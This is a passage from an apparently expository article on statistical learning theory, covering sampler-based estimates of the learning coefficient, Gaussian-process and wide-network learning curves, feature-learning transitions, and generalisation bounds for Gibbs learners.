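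Urdshals, Lau and colleagues estimated λ for checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). They compared it with how coarsely they could round each model's weights before the loss rose by 0.5. The theory predicts that a model with a larger λ occupies a smaller region of low loss and so needs more precise weights. Over a large range of training steps, the number of rounding levels needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

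This is encouraging, but the test is less demanding than the R² suggests. Both quantities rose as training progressed, and the linear fits leave out some checkpoints. The theory also predicts a straight line for the number of bits (the logarithm of the number of levels), and only for small increases in loss. A straight line can't show whether the estimates are the right size. Urdshals and colleagues list a likely gap between estimated and true values as a main limitation, along with sensitivity to the sampler's settings.

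Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, could check the size of λ estimates because they used deep linear networks with known values of λ, the largest with about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most redundant solutions but was accurate at less redundant ones. At the less redundant solutions, two samplers that adapt their step sizes gave estimates that varied less than SGLD's but were systematically too high. All the samplers could give unbiased estimates at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs failed numerically at those step sizes.

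Hitchcock and Hoogland's preferred sampler, which scales its steps by a running average of recent gradients, was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at putting networks in the right order. When the step size was too large, its failure was obvious. They also tested it on a small transformer, where they found that plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning. They point out that the existing convergence proofs don't apply to deep linear networks, whose gradients grow too fast, so nobody can yet explain why local sampling works as well as it does.

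A sampler can also miss parts of what a network has learned. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) considers a pattern in the data that barely affects the gradients near the trained weights. Under certain conditions, the sampler then follows nearly the same path as it would without the pattern, so the estimate is unlikely to reflect the pattern.

### Small volumes and finite data

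Even a perfect sampler would give a biased estimate at a finite s. For y = abx with ab = 0, the exact average gives an estimate of about

½ − 1/(0.58 + ln 2s)

This is 0.29 at s = 30, the setting that *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used for small transformers. With a million examples, m/ln m is about 72,000, and the estimate is still only 0.42 instead of 0.5. The gap comes from the logarithm in the volume law, whose effect fades extremely slowly. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) examines how the scale and step size affect estimates for a toy loss of the same form, u²v². Such a bias matters less when researchers only want to know whether λ rose or fell during training, provided the bias stays about the same.

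The theory itself has a similar limitation, because it describes a fixed model as m goes to infinity. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls it "inherently asymptotic" and uses λ to derive bounds for finite sample sizes. A value of λ doesn't show how much data a network needs before λ/m describes its error well.

The other main objection is that the theory assumes Bayesian learning, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favours. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) judges it "likely false" that training real networks draws samples from the posterior. Langevin sampling would draw such samples in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. *Math for AI safety*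 (2026) lists as a central open question whether the geometry behind λ predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

There are some reasons to expect a connection. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) argues that gradient descent settles into a modified posterior that also depends on which regions it can reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that noisy gradient descent tends to move from less singular regions towards more singular ones, with a pull that becomes extremely strong close to the more singular ones. That analysis requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, which excludes networks with the widely used ReLU units.

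## What sets the exponent when there is always finer detail to learn?

A Bayes learner with a fixed number of parameters eventually has an error of about λ/m, but some targets have no fixed number of parameters. Outdoor temperature, for example, has a daily cycle, smaller changes as clouds pass, and still smaller ones within each second. However much data the learner has, finer detail is left to learn. Its error then falls as a different power of m, and the exponent depends on how quickly the details shrink and how noisy the data are.

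### Learning a whole function

Gaussian-process regression is a Bayesian method whose hypotheses are functions. Its prior makes the function's values at any set of inputs jointly normal, and a covariance function specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Each label is now a number, equal to the true function's value plus noise of variance σ², and ε is the mean squared difference between the learner's prediction and the true function.

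We can write any such function as a sum of fixed components, like the harmonics of a musical note. Each component has an independent random coefficient with mean zero and variance λ_i. (These variances are unrelated to the learning coefficient λ.) The first component has the largest variance, and later ones describe finer detail. Before any data arrive, the error is the sum of all the λ_i.

Suppose the learner knew every coefficient except one. The m examples would then act as m noisy measurements of that coefficient, and its posterior variance would be 1/(1/λ_i + m/σ²). In reality the learner is also unsure about the other coefficients, and its errors in them disturb the measurements much as noise does. If we add these errors to the noise and sum over all components, we get

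ε = Σ [1/λ_i + m/(σ² + ε)]^(−1)

The error appears on both sides of this formula, so we have to solve the equation for it. Sollich and Halees derive the formula in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* by working out how one more example changes the learner's uncertainty. They treat m as continuous and replace the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages, so the result is approximate, though it becomes exact when the noise is very large. Malzahn and Opper reached the same formula from the partition function, assuming that the learner's expected error is the same at every input.

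### Deriving the two exponents

Suppose the variances fall as a power law, λ_i = i^(−a), with a above 1 so that their sum is finite. The exponent of the learning curve follows in four steps:

1. Let c = (σ² + ε)/m. A component with a variance far above c contributes about c to the error, because the data determine its coefficient well. A component with a variance far below c contributes its full λ_i, because the learner knows almost nothing about it.
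2. The number of components above the cutoff c is k = c^(−1/a).
3. Those k components contribute about kc, which is c^(1−1/a). The sum of the variances below the cutoff is also of order c^(1−1/a), so ε is too.
4. With noisy data, ε eventually becomes much smaller than σ², so c is about σ²/m and **ε ~ m^(−(1−1/a))**. Without noise, c is ε/m, and solving for ε gives **ε ~ m^(−(a−1))**.

When a = 2, for example, the error falls as 1/√m with noise and as 1/m without it. The table gives solutions of the self-consistent formula for λ_i = 1/i², where the error before any data is 1.64, along with two lower bounds:

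| Examples (m) | No noise, predicted | No noise, lower bound | Noise σ² = 0.05, predicted | Noise σ² = 0.05, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00010 | 0.0036 | 0.0035 |

With ten examples, the noise hardly matters, since most of the error comes from parts of the function that the learner hasn't seen. With 10,000 examples, the error is about 15 times higher with noise than without it, because the learner needs many examples to average out the noise in each coefficient.

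The number of components above the cutoff grows in proportion to m without noise, at about 0.64 per example, but only as √m with noise. In the noisy case it rises from about 32 at m = 100 to 430 at m = 10,000. The noisy learner therefore behaves like an ordinary regression with k coefficients and an error of order σ²k/m, except that k grows with m.

The exponent a depends on how smooth the functions are. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck covariance, which produces jagged functions, has a = 2 for one input variable. The radial basis function (RBF) covariance produces extremely smooth functions, and its variances fall faster than any power. With noisy data, its learning curve is close to σ²/m, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the fixed-dimension rate.

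When the inputs have many dimensions, it can take many examples for the power law to appear. Each example reduces the learner's uncertainty only within about one length scale l, the distance over which the function changes noticeably. If the inputs fill a unit cube in d dimensions, the number of examples needed for a clear improvement grows as (1/l)^d. With l = 0.1, that is about 10 examples in one dimension and 10,000 in four.

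### What is proved about these curves

The lower bound for noisy data in the table is a theorem. Opper and Vivarelli, in *General Bounds on Bayes Errors for Regression with Gaussian Processes*, proved that

ε ≥ Σ σ²λ_i/(σ² + mλ_i)

This is the self-consistent formula without the ε on the right-hand side, so it treats each component as if the learner already knew all the others. The proof uses a 1938 lemma by Rudolf Peierls. The learner's uncertainty is a matrix whose off-diagonal entries describe how easily the learner can confuse one component with another at the sampled inputs. By the lemma, ignoring those entries can only make the calculated error smaller.

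The same formula is also an upper bound on the learner's average error at its own training inputs. Opper and Vivarelli expected the errors at training inputs and new inputs to approach each other as m grows, which would make the bound exact in the limit, but they did not prove this. In their simulations, the bound was tighter with more noise, smoother functions and fewer input dimensions. Without noise, the bound is zero for any m, so it is useless.

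Micchelli and Wahba proved that, without noise, the error is at least the sum of all the variances after the first m. Their proof gives the learner the unrealistic advantage of measuring any m components directly instead of observing the function at m inputs. For power-law variances, the sum is of order m^(−(a−1)), so no learner can beat the noise-free exponent.

According to Sollich and Halees, the exponent for noisy data agrees with known exact results. They knew of an exact calculation of the noise-free exponent only for the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck case, where it also agrees.

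In simulations with up to 300 examples, the formula was generally closer to the true curve than any of the bounds. It was less accurate for normally distributed inputs than for evenly spread ones. With normally distributed inputs in four dimensions, the true error was sometimes lower than predicted, so the formula is not a lower bound.

### Kernels and very wide networks

The Gaussian-process learner's average prediction equals the prediction of kernel ridge regression, a standard non-Bayesian method. The covariance function becomes the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, and σ² becomes the strength of the penalty on complicated functions. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, used the self-consistent formula to calculate the error in each component separately. They derived the formula both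 with Sollich's approximation and with the replica method.

Their version doesn't assume that the target comes from the learner's prior. Each new example removes a larger percentage of the error in components with larger λ_i, so the kernel determines the order of learning. If most of the target's variance is in components with small λ_i, the learner makes slow progress, even if the target looks simple to a person.

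The theory also covers some neural networks. If the hidden layers are extremely wide and the starting weights have a suitable scale, training by gradient descent until the training error is zero gives the same predictions as regression with a fixed kernel, called the neural tangent kernel. Bordelon and colleagues tested their formulas on kernel regression and on wide networks trained by gradient descent, using artificial data and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They report that the theory fits both "remarkably well". The MNIST result is encouraging because real images don't come from a convenient mathematical distribution. But the calculation requires the kernel's spectrum and the target's components, so it is easier to use for explaining a learning curve than for forecasting one on a new problem.

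When the input has many dimensions, the learning curve can have long steps. Suppose the inputs are D-dimensional vectors spread evenly over a sphere. There are then about D linear components, D²/2 quadratic ones and D³/6 cubic ones. Components of the same degree have the same λ_i. After on the order of D² examples, the learner knows the linear part perfectly, is still learning the quadratic part, and has learned nothing about the cubic part.

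In *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Networks*, Dietrich, Opper and Sompolinsky had earlier calculated similar steps for support vector machines, which classify inputs with a kernel. Their example target is half linear and half quadratic. While m is of order D, the error falls to a plateau at 25%, because the machine can't yet estimate the quadratic coefficients. Once m is of order D², the error falls again, as about 0.25D²/m. There are about D²/2 coefficients to learn, so this equals 0.50 divided by the number of examples per coefficient. The constant 0.50 is the same as for a perceptron that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the data.

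When the target was purely linear, a quadratic machine's unused quadratic coefficients did surprisingly little harm. The machine still learned the target from on the order of D examples, though its error fell as m^(−2/3) instead of 1/m.

### Networks that learn their features

Unlike a kernel, whose components are fixed before training, a network of ordinary width can adjust its hidden neurons to the target, which could let it learn cubic and finer detail from far fewer examples. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) calculated the lowest possible error for such a network.

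The teacher is a network with D inputs and one hidden layer of k neurons, where k is proportional to D. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed activation function to it. The network multiplies each result by a readout weight, sums them and adds noise. The student is a Bayes learner with the same architecture. The number of hidden weights, kD, is proportional to D², so the researchers let m grow in proportion to D² as well.

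With D = 150 and k = 75, there are 11,250 hidden weights. The quadratic part of the teacher's function has about 11,300 coefficients, so a student with a few examples per weight can learn much of it. The cubic part has about 574,000 coefficients, far too many to estimate separately. But the same hidden weights determine all of them, so a student that finds the teacher's neurons needs no further examples to learn the cubic part.

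Barbier and colleagues found two phases. In the universal phase, the student learns the linear and quadratic parts without identifying any of the teacher's neurons. The finer parts act as noise, and the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are ±1 or come from a normal distribution. In the specialisation phase, the student's neurons align with the teacher's, and the error is lower and falls faster.

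The change between the phases is sudden. For ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, the calculated transition is at about 5.54D² examples, given normally distributed weights, equal readouts, k = D/2 and a noise variance of 0.1. With D = 150, that is about 125,000 examples, or 11 per hidden weight.

The activation function also matters. If it is odd, so that reversing the input's sign reverses the output's, there is no quadratic part. The linear part is already known and the student can learn nothing else without specialising, so its error stays constant until the jump. If the activation is purely quadratic and the weights are normally distributed, specialisation never happens, because many different sets of neurons give exactly the same outputs and cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

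### The better solution can be hard to find

As with the Ising perceptron, practical algorithms can miss a good solution even when the data contain enough information to find it. In the ReLU example, the researchers sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through weight space. The sampler stayed at the specialised solution, with the predicted low error, when it started at the teacher's weights, but its error stayed at the universal level when it started at random weights.

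Some runs found the specialised solution from a random start, with this sampler and with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. But the training time seemed to grow exponentially with D. A polynomial-time message-passing algorithm reaches the universal error at every sample size, but by construction it can't specialise. It is an open question whether any fast algorithm can do better on these targets.

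Later in 2025, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues found in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* that the difficulty depends on the network. With equal readouts and tanh neurons, whose output rises smoothly from −1 to 1, the sampler reached the specialised error even from random weights. With normally distributed readouts, the experiments were inconclusive.

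The later paper also shows that when the readouts differ, the student needs less data to find neurons with larger readouts, because they have more influence on the labels. In one example, the strong neurons' readouts are three times as large as the weak neurons', and the student finds the strong neurons first and the weak ones at a second transition. If the readouts vary continuously, there is an endless sequence of transitions.

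All these results come from the replica method with extra assumptions, and Barbier and colleagues do not expect their formulas to be exact. For the purely quadratic network, where a rigorous answer is known, their equations wrongly predicted some specialisation, although the calculated free entropy was within 1% of the correct value. Barbier and colleagues could not rule out a numerical error as the cause. The formulas agree closely with simulations, which suggests they are good approximations, but most simulations of the specialised phase started from the teacher's weights.

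*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with several hidden layers. Specialisation in these networks spreads from the layers near the input to the deeper ones, and training algorithms can again get stuck at worse solutions.

### Features that become learnable one at a time

A long sequence of transitions can add up to a smooth power law. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) calculated the exponent for a teacher whose readouts v_i fall as i^(−β), with β above 1/2. The Bayesian student knows everything about the teacher except its features, which is their term for the hidden neurons' weight vectors.

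The calculation isolates one feature at a time. As with the Gaussian process, the student's errors about all the other features act as extra noise, so feature i has a signal-to-noise ratio of

snr_i = (m/D) × v_i²/(σ² + ε)

The factor of D appears because a feature consists of D weights, which have to share the information in the data. The overlap q between the student's version of the feature and the teacher's is the value that maximises

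snr_i × g(q) + q + ln(1−q)

Here g(q) is the average product of the outputs of two neurons with overlap q, so the first term favors agreement with the data. The other two terms act as an entropy and fall without limit as q approaches 1.

Nguyen and Barbier consider only activation functions with no quadratic part, which include all odd functions. They remove the linear part of the target because the student can learn it from relatively few examples. The rest of g(q) is at most of order q³ when q is small, whereas the entropy terms are about −q²/2. For a small overlap with the feature, the loss from entropy therefore exceeds the gain from g(q), and zero overlap remains a local optimum however much data there is. The student can improve only by jumping to a large overlap. For a cubic neuron, where g(q) = q³, the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.64 at snr_i = 1.456.

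The total error ε is the sum of v_i²[g(1) − g(q_i)] over all features. Since ε also appears in each signal-to-noise ratio, the equations form a closed set.

### How the jumps add up to a power law

Let k_c be the number of features above the threshold, which Nguyen and Barbier call the effective width. The exponents follow from what each feature contributes to the error:

1. A learned feature contributes an error of order D/m. For the cubic neuron, the exact amount is between 1.00 and 1.07 times (σ² + ε)D/m, about the same as for D coefficients in ordinary regression.
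2. A feature below the threshold contributes about v_i², because the student knows nothing about it.
3. The weakest learnable feature has v_i² of order D/m. Since v_i² falls as i^(−2β), k_c grows as (m/D)^(1/(2β)).
4. The learned and unlearned features then contribute errors of the same order, so the total is of order k_c D/m, which falls as **m^(1/(2β)−1)**.
5. When m reaches the order of k^(2β)D, even the weakest feature is learnable. The effective width stops growing, and the error falls as **1/m**.

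The table gives solutions of their equations for cubic neurons with 1,000 features, β = 1 and a noise variance equal to the signal's. The error is a percentage of the signal's variance:

| Examples per input (m/D) | Learnable features (k_c) | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 203 | 0.44% |
| 1,000,000 | 646 | 0.098% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.010% |

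At first, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of just over three, as expected for 1/√m. At the end, it cuts the error by a factor of nearly ten. The last feature becomes learnable at about 2.4 million examples per input.

The slow exponent equals the Gaussian process's exponent for noisy data when a = 2β, because the feature's squared strength v_i² takes the place of the variance λ_i and in both cases the learner learns weaker parts of the target as it gets more data. The condition β > 1/2 also matches a > 1. But the learner estimates a Gaussian-process component gradually, as a single number, while a feature has D weights and becomes learnable suddenly. With many features, each jump is too small to see in the total error.

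The two learners can share an exponent and still need very different amounts of data. A kernel method would need on the order of D³ examples to learn anything from the cubic teacher, while the best possible student could find the strongest feature with on the order of D examples. Comparing exponents alone can therefore hide most of the benefit of learning features.

Nguyen and Barbier acknowledge that earlier papers obtained or anticipated the same exponents, some for networks with only a few hidden neurons. Their contribution is to locate each transition and calculate each feature's overlap when the width is proportional to D.

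### Testing the theory with a sampler and with Adam

Nguyen and Barbier tested the equations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with D = 200 inputs and 100 hidden neurons. The errors and overlaps agreed with the predictions in every setting they tried. But they started the first k_c of the sampler's neurons at the teacher's values and the rest at random, so the experiment tests how closely the student matches the teacher on the learnable features, not whether k_c is the right number of them. From a random start, the sampler could have taken exponentially long.

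To save computing time, they drew one network from the posterior for each dataset and halved its error, since the Gibbs learner's average squared error is exactly twice the Bayes learner's.

In the experiments with Adam, the student was not given the answer. The teacher again had 200 inputs and 100 tanh neurons, with β = 1, and the student's width ranged from 10 to 100. With 40,000 examples, or two per hidden weight in the teacher, a narrower student had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher. At each sample size, test error was lowest at a particular width and higher for wider students.

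According to the theory, features below the threshold look just like extra noise, so the labels are statistically equivalent to those of a smaller, noisier teacher with k_c neurons. A single trained network with many more neurons than this uses the extra ones to fit noise. The Bayesian student has the teacher's full width but still achieves the lowest possible error, because it averages over the posterior instead of relying on one network.

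The theory also suggests that the width should grow as (m/D)^(1/(2β)), so for β = 1, a student with four times as much data should be twice as wide. Using this rule requires estimating β, which is hard without already knowing the teacher's features. Below the best width, the error fell roughly as the width to the power 1−2β, the same rate at which the total strength of the features that the student has no neurons for falls.

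When Nguyen and Barbier set the student's width close to k_c, the error followed both predicted exponents. The main discrepancy was at large sample sizes, where Adam failed to learn about 5% of the features, all of them among the weakest, and the error fell more slowly than 1/m. It is unclear whether a computational barrier or the training settings caused this. Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam learns features in the same way as the Bayes learner but with a higher threshold. If the threshold is higher only by a constant factor, the exponents don't change.

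Adam also did worse with the student's readouts fixed at the correct values, because training was then more likely to get stuck. Letting the readouts vary helped Adam escape, and the student still eventually recovered the teacher's values.

### What remains unproved, and what a second layer changes

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic. It assumes that errors in learning the other features behave like normally distributed noise, that each overlap is nearly the same in every random draw from the posterior, and that different features hardly interfere with each other. They prove only the last assumption, and only for features of equal strength. Their equations recover the 2025 replica result for networks with many readouts of similar size, which gives the derivation some support.

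The jumps also depend on the activation function. For a single ReLU neuron, the overlap rises smoothly from the start. For a neuron that outputs the absolute value of its weighted sum, the overlap starts to rise at a threshold, but without a jump. Nguyen and Barbier expect the exponents to hold for such functions even if there are no jumps.

A second hidden layer changes the exponent. With widths k₁ and k₂, both proportional to D, the student learns nothing until m is of order k₁D. It then learns the first layer and the strongest features of the second layer in a single jump, because neither layer can be learned without the other. From then on, the error is of order k₁D/m, regardless of the strengths of the second-layer features.

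This happens because the first-layer neurons are all similarly important, so the student has to learn all of them at once. Their k₁D weights then contribute most of the error, or at least as much as anything else. The number of learnable second-layer features still grows as a power of m, but this growth affects only the constant. The slow power law of the one-layer network therefore requires features of very unequal strength in the layer that contributes most of the error. The two-layer result rests on a formula that Nguyen and Barbier adapted from the replica calculation for deep networks, and their simulations agree with it.

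## How far can a Gibbs learner's test error exceed its training error?

The curves so far describe a learner's error on new cases, and most of the calculations require knowing the target or the prior it came from. Someone training a model can always see the training error, but it is usually lower than the test error because the learner chose its hypothesis to fit the training examples. For a Gibbs learner at a temperature above zero, an exact formula gives the average gap between the two errors, whatever the prior or the source of data.

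Research on the gap uses a slightly different temperature scale. The learner draws a hypothesis with probability proportional to

prior × e^(−γ × mean training loss)

where the loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, or a squared difference. On the earlier scale each mistake multiplied a hypothesis's weight by e^(−1/T), so γ = m/T. If γ stays fixed while m grows, each example counts for less and less.

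### The exact formula

Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, proved that

average gap = [I(W;S) + L(W;S)] / γ

Here S is the dataset and W is the hypothesis the learner draws. I is their mutual information, the relative entropy between their joint distribution and the product of their marginals. L is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), the relative entropy with those two distributions swapped. The symmetrised information is I + L.

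To derive the formula, we compare the learner's loss on S in two situations. In the first, the learner trains on S, so the loss is its training error. In the second, it trains on a separate dataset from the same source, so S is new to it and the loss is its test error.

1. The symmetrised information is the average of ln P(w|s) in the first situation minus its average in the second. The definitions of I and L also contain ln P(w), but this has the same average in both situations and drops out.
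2. For a Gibbs learner, ln P(w|s) = ln prior(w) − γ × (loss of w on s) − ln Z(s).
3. The prior term depends only on the hypothesis, and the partition function Z only on the dataset. Each has the same average in both situations, so both cancel.
4. What remains is γ × (test error − training error).

The formula avoids the need to average ln Z, which is so hard that the replica method was developed to do it. However, the symmetrised information is usually just as hard to calculate. The formula still implies that the average gap is never negative. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* that the formula holds even if the examples aren't independent.

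Suppose a learner sees one toss of a fair coin and has to guess the next. After a head, guessing heads has a training error of zero and guessing tails has one of 100%. With γ = 2, the learner guesses heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. Its training error is 12% and its test error is 50%, so the gap is 38 percentage points. The symmetrised information is 0.76 nats, and dividing it by γ gives 0.38, which equals the gap.

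### Bounds that depend only on the temperature

A simple bound follows if the loss is well behaved, meaning that for any fixed hypothesis it varies between examples no more wildly than a normal variable with standard deviation σ. Xu and Raginsky had shown that any learner's average gap is then at most √(2σ²I/m). For the Gibbs learner, I is at most γ times the gap, because L can't be negative. Substituting this and solving for the gap gives

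average gap ≤ 2σ²γ/m

A loss between 0 and 1 has σ of at most ½, so its bound is γ/(2m).

Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, halved this bound for large m. They proved that I and L become equal as m grows if γ is fixed and the loss is bounded. The new bound, γ/(4m), is the best possible because the gap for a fair coin approaches it as m grows. With 100 tosses and γ = 10, the bound is 2.5% and the actual gap is about 2.1%.

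The bound gets worse as the temperature falls. At zero temperature, the learner guesses whichever side came up more often, and the gap after 100 tosses is 4.0%, but γ/(4m) is infinite. If T is fixed, more data don't tighten the bound, because γ = m/T and so γ/(2m) is 1/(2T) for any number of examples. At T = 1, this is 50%.

For the bound to shrink, γ has to grow more slowly than m, so the temperature has to rise as the data accumulate. Zhu and Bu found that at fixed γ the information between W and S falls as 1/m. For a Bayes learner with a fixed number of parameters, that information grows as λ ln m. The learner with fixed γ ends up with a hypothesis that depends on the source of the data but hardly at all on the particular dataset, and γ limits its precision however large m gets.

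### A small gap with a large error

Suppose the learner has to estimate the mean of a quantity with variance σ², using squared loss and a flat prior. The mean training loss of a guess w is (w − sample average)² plus a constant. The Gibbs distribution is therefore normal, centred on the sample average, with variance 1/(2γ). This gives

- training error: σ² − σ²/m + 1/(2γ)
- test error: σ² + σ²/m + 1/(2γ)

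The gap is 2σ²/m at every temperature. The table shows the errors for σ² = 1 and m = 100:

| γ | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 50.99 | 51.01 | 0.02 |

The thermal noise, 1/(2γ), adds the same amount to the training and test errors, so it cancels out of the gap between them. The first row is the usual Bayesian posterior for normal data with a known variance. The learner in the last row has the same gap, but its predictions are close to random guesses.

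If the prior is normal with variance v instead of flat, Aminian and colleagues' formula for the gap is 2σ²/m multiplied by v/(v + 1/(2γ)). As γ approaches zero, the gap disappears because the learner ignores the data and draws from its prior. A bound on the gap is therefore useful only when the training error is also low. Lowering the temperature reduces the training error, but it also makes the simple bounds fail.

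### From averages to high probability

The exact formula averages over datasets, but people usually have only one. PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability for the dataset at hand (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They require a prior that doesn't depend on the data. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, give a version for a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior, with a short proof:

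1. Let κ be the relative entropy between two biased coins, one with the hypothesis's training error as its bias and the other with its test error. For any fixed hypothesis and a loss between 0 and 1, the average of e^(mκ) over datasets is at most 2√m.
2. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so this limit also holds on average for a hypothesis drawn from the prior.
3. Drawing from the posterior instead changes a hypothesis's probability by the ratio posterior/prior. If we divide e^(mκ) by this ratio, the average is again at most 2√m.
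4. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ (Markov's inequality). So with probability at least 1−δ,

mκ ≤ ln(posterior/prior) + ln(2√m/δ)

When the training error is zero, κ equals −ln(1−ε), which is the energy per example in a realisable problem. If the learner picks one rule from a finite class with equal prior weights, the ratio is |F|, so the result is close to the cardinality bound. The bound is much tighter for a learner whose posterior stays near its prior.

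Other versions bound the average error over the whole posterior and replace the logarithm of the ratio with the relative entropy between posterior and prior. For a fixed γ, the Gibbs distribution is the one that minimises

mean training error + (relative entropy to the prior)/γ

and its minimum value is −(ln Z)/γ, a free energy. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) proves that the Gibbs distribution also minimises a tighter bound due to Olivier Catoni. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* combines the two terms into one integral over the prior. If the variance of the excess loss is at most proportional to its mean, the error bound then falls roughly as λ ln(m)/m instead of 1/√m.

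These bounds can also cover a learner that hasn't reached equilibrium. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, studied gradient descent with added noise, which has the Gibbs distribution as its equilibrium. By a version of the second law of thermodynamics, the relative entropy between the learner's current distribution and equilibrium never increases. If training starts from the prior, it follows that

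relative entropy to the prior ≤ γ × (initial loss − current loss)

where both losses are averages over random runs. The partition function cancels here too. The resulting bound on the gap doesn't depend on the training time or the number of parameters. With 10,000 examples, an average initial loss of ½ and γ = 100, it is 5% at 95% confidence. At γ = 10,000 it is 50%.

No bound that uses only γ and m can do much better at low temperatures. A large network can fit random yes/no labels almost perfectly, and its test error is then 50%. Such a bound has to allow for this gap between training and test error even when the real labels are easy to learn.

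### Using the volume of everything that fits

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, let the bound depend on the data. Suppose the learner draws a hypothesis h. For any margin r, let V(r) be the total prior weight of all hypotheses whose training error is at most r above that of h. The partition function is at least the contribution of these hypotheses, so

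Z ≥ V(r) × e^(−γ(training error of h + r))

Putting this into the PAC-Bayes bound gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

mκ ≤ γr + ln(1/V(r)) + ln(2√m/δ)

We can choose the r that minimizes the right-hand side. A larger r includes more hypotheses but also increases the penalty γr, so at low temperatures only hypotheses that fit about as well as h, or better, are useful. The gap is smaller when these hypotheses have a larger total volume.

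Two choices of r connect this bound to simpler ones. With r = 1, V is 1 for a loss between 0 and 1, and the bound is again of order γ/m. With r = 0, the γ term disappears and V is at least the prior weight of the hypotheses with the lowest training error, so the bound stays finite down to zero temperature if that weight is positive. In a realisable problem, these hypotheses form the version space, and ln(1/V) is the total information in the labels. When K out of |F| equally likely rules tie for the lowest training error, the main term is ln(|F|/K)/m.

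The improvement is too small to matter for the apple-sorting learner. After forty apples have ruled out every cutoff except the true one, the bound is 18% at 95% confidence, compared with 13% from the cardinality bound. Most of the 18% comes from the last term, ln(2√m/δ).

Maurer's result supports the common belief that networks generalise better when training ends in a wide, flat region of low loss. But V includes all such regions, even those far from h, so the width of one region does not determine V on its own. A standard objection to the belief is that rescaling a network's parameters can make a wide region narrow without changing any predictions. This objection does not apply to V, because rescaling the parameters changes the prior in the same way and leaves V unchanged.

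### What has to be measured

To use Maurer's bound, we need to know how much of the prior fits the training data about as well as the learner does. For a dataset like MNIST, with 10,000 examples, a test error of about 1% and γ = 100,000, Maurer estimates that the best r is about 0.001 and V is about e^(−100), or 4 × 10^(−44). So good generalisation requires only a tiny fraction of the prior to fit well, but nobody could find that fraction by drawing networks at random. Maurer concedes that the bound "seems incomputable".

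Maurer and colleagues found a more practical quantity. The derivative of −ln Z with respect to γ is the mean training error, so −ln Z is the area under the curve of mean training error from zero up to the learner's γ. If the area is A and the learner draws a hypothesis with zero training error, its test error is at most

2[A + ln(2√m/δ)]/m

This requires running the learner at a series of temperatures, using only the training data. At low temperatures, the training error can be close to zero for both real and random labels. But with real labels, it falls at higher temperatures than with random labels, so the area is smaller. For example, if the mean training error falls as λ/γ, the area grows only as λ ln γ.

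In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers was trained on 8,000 MNIST digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. With the real labels, the mean training error fell from 50% at γ = 0 to 17% at γ = 500 and 10% at γ = 1,000, and the bound on test error was only slightly above the actual test error. With random labels, the training error fell to about 10% or less at γ = 64,000, but the bound correctly stayed above 50%.

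That close fit depends on a heuristic correction. Maurer and colleagues sampled with noisy gradient descent, which only approximates the Gibbs distribution, and a rigorous correction would need impractically small steps. So they multiplied the area by a factor that brings the bound on random labels down to 50%, and assumed that the same factor is right for real labels. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for a task based on CIFAR-10 photographs. Both factors lower the bound, which could be too low if the assumption is wrong, though it wasn't in any of their tests. With all ten MNIST digits as separate classes, the bounds were 25% and 20% for networks with test errors of 3.4% and 1.8%. These were better than earlier bounds for the same architectures, but still 7 to 11 times the test error.

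### When the network is infinitely wide

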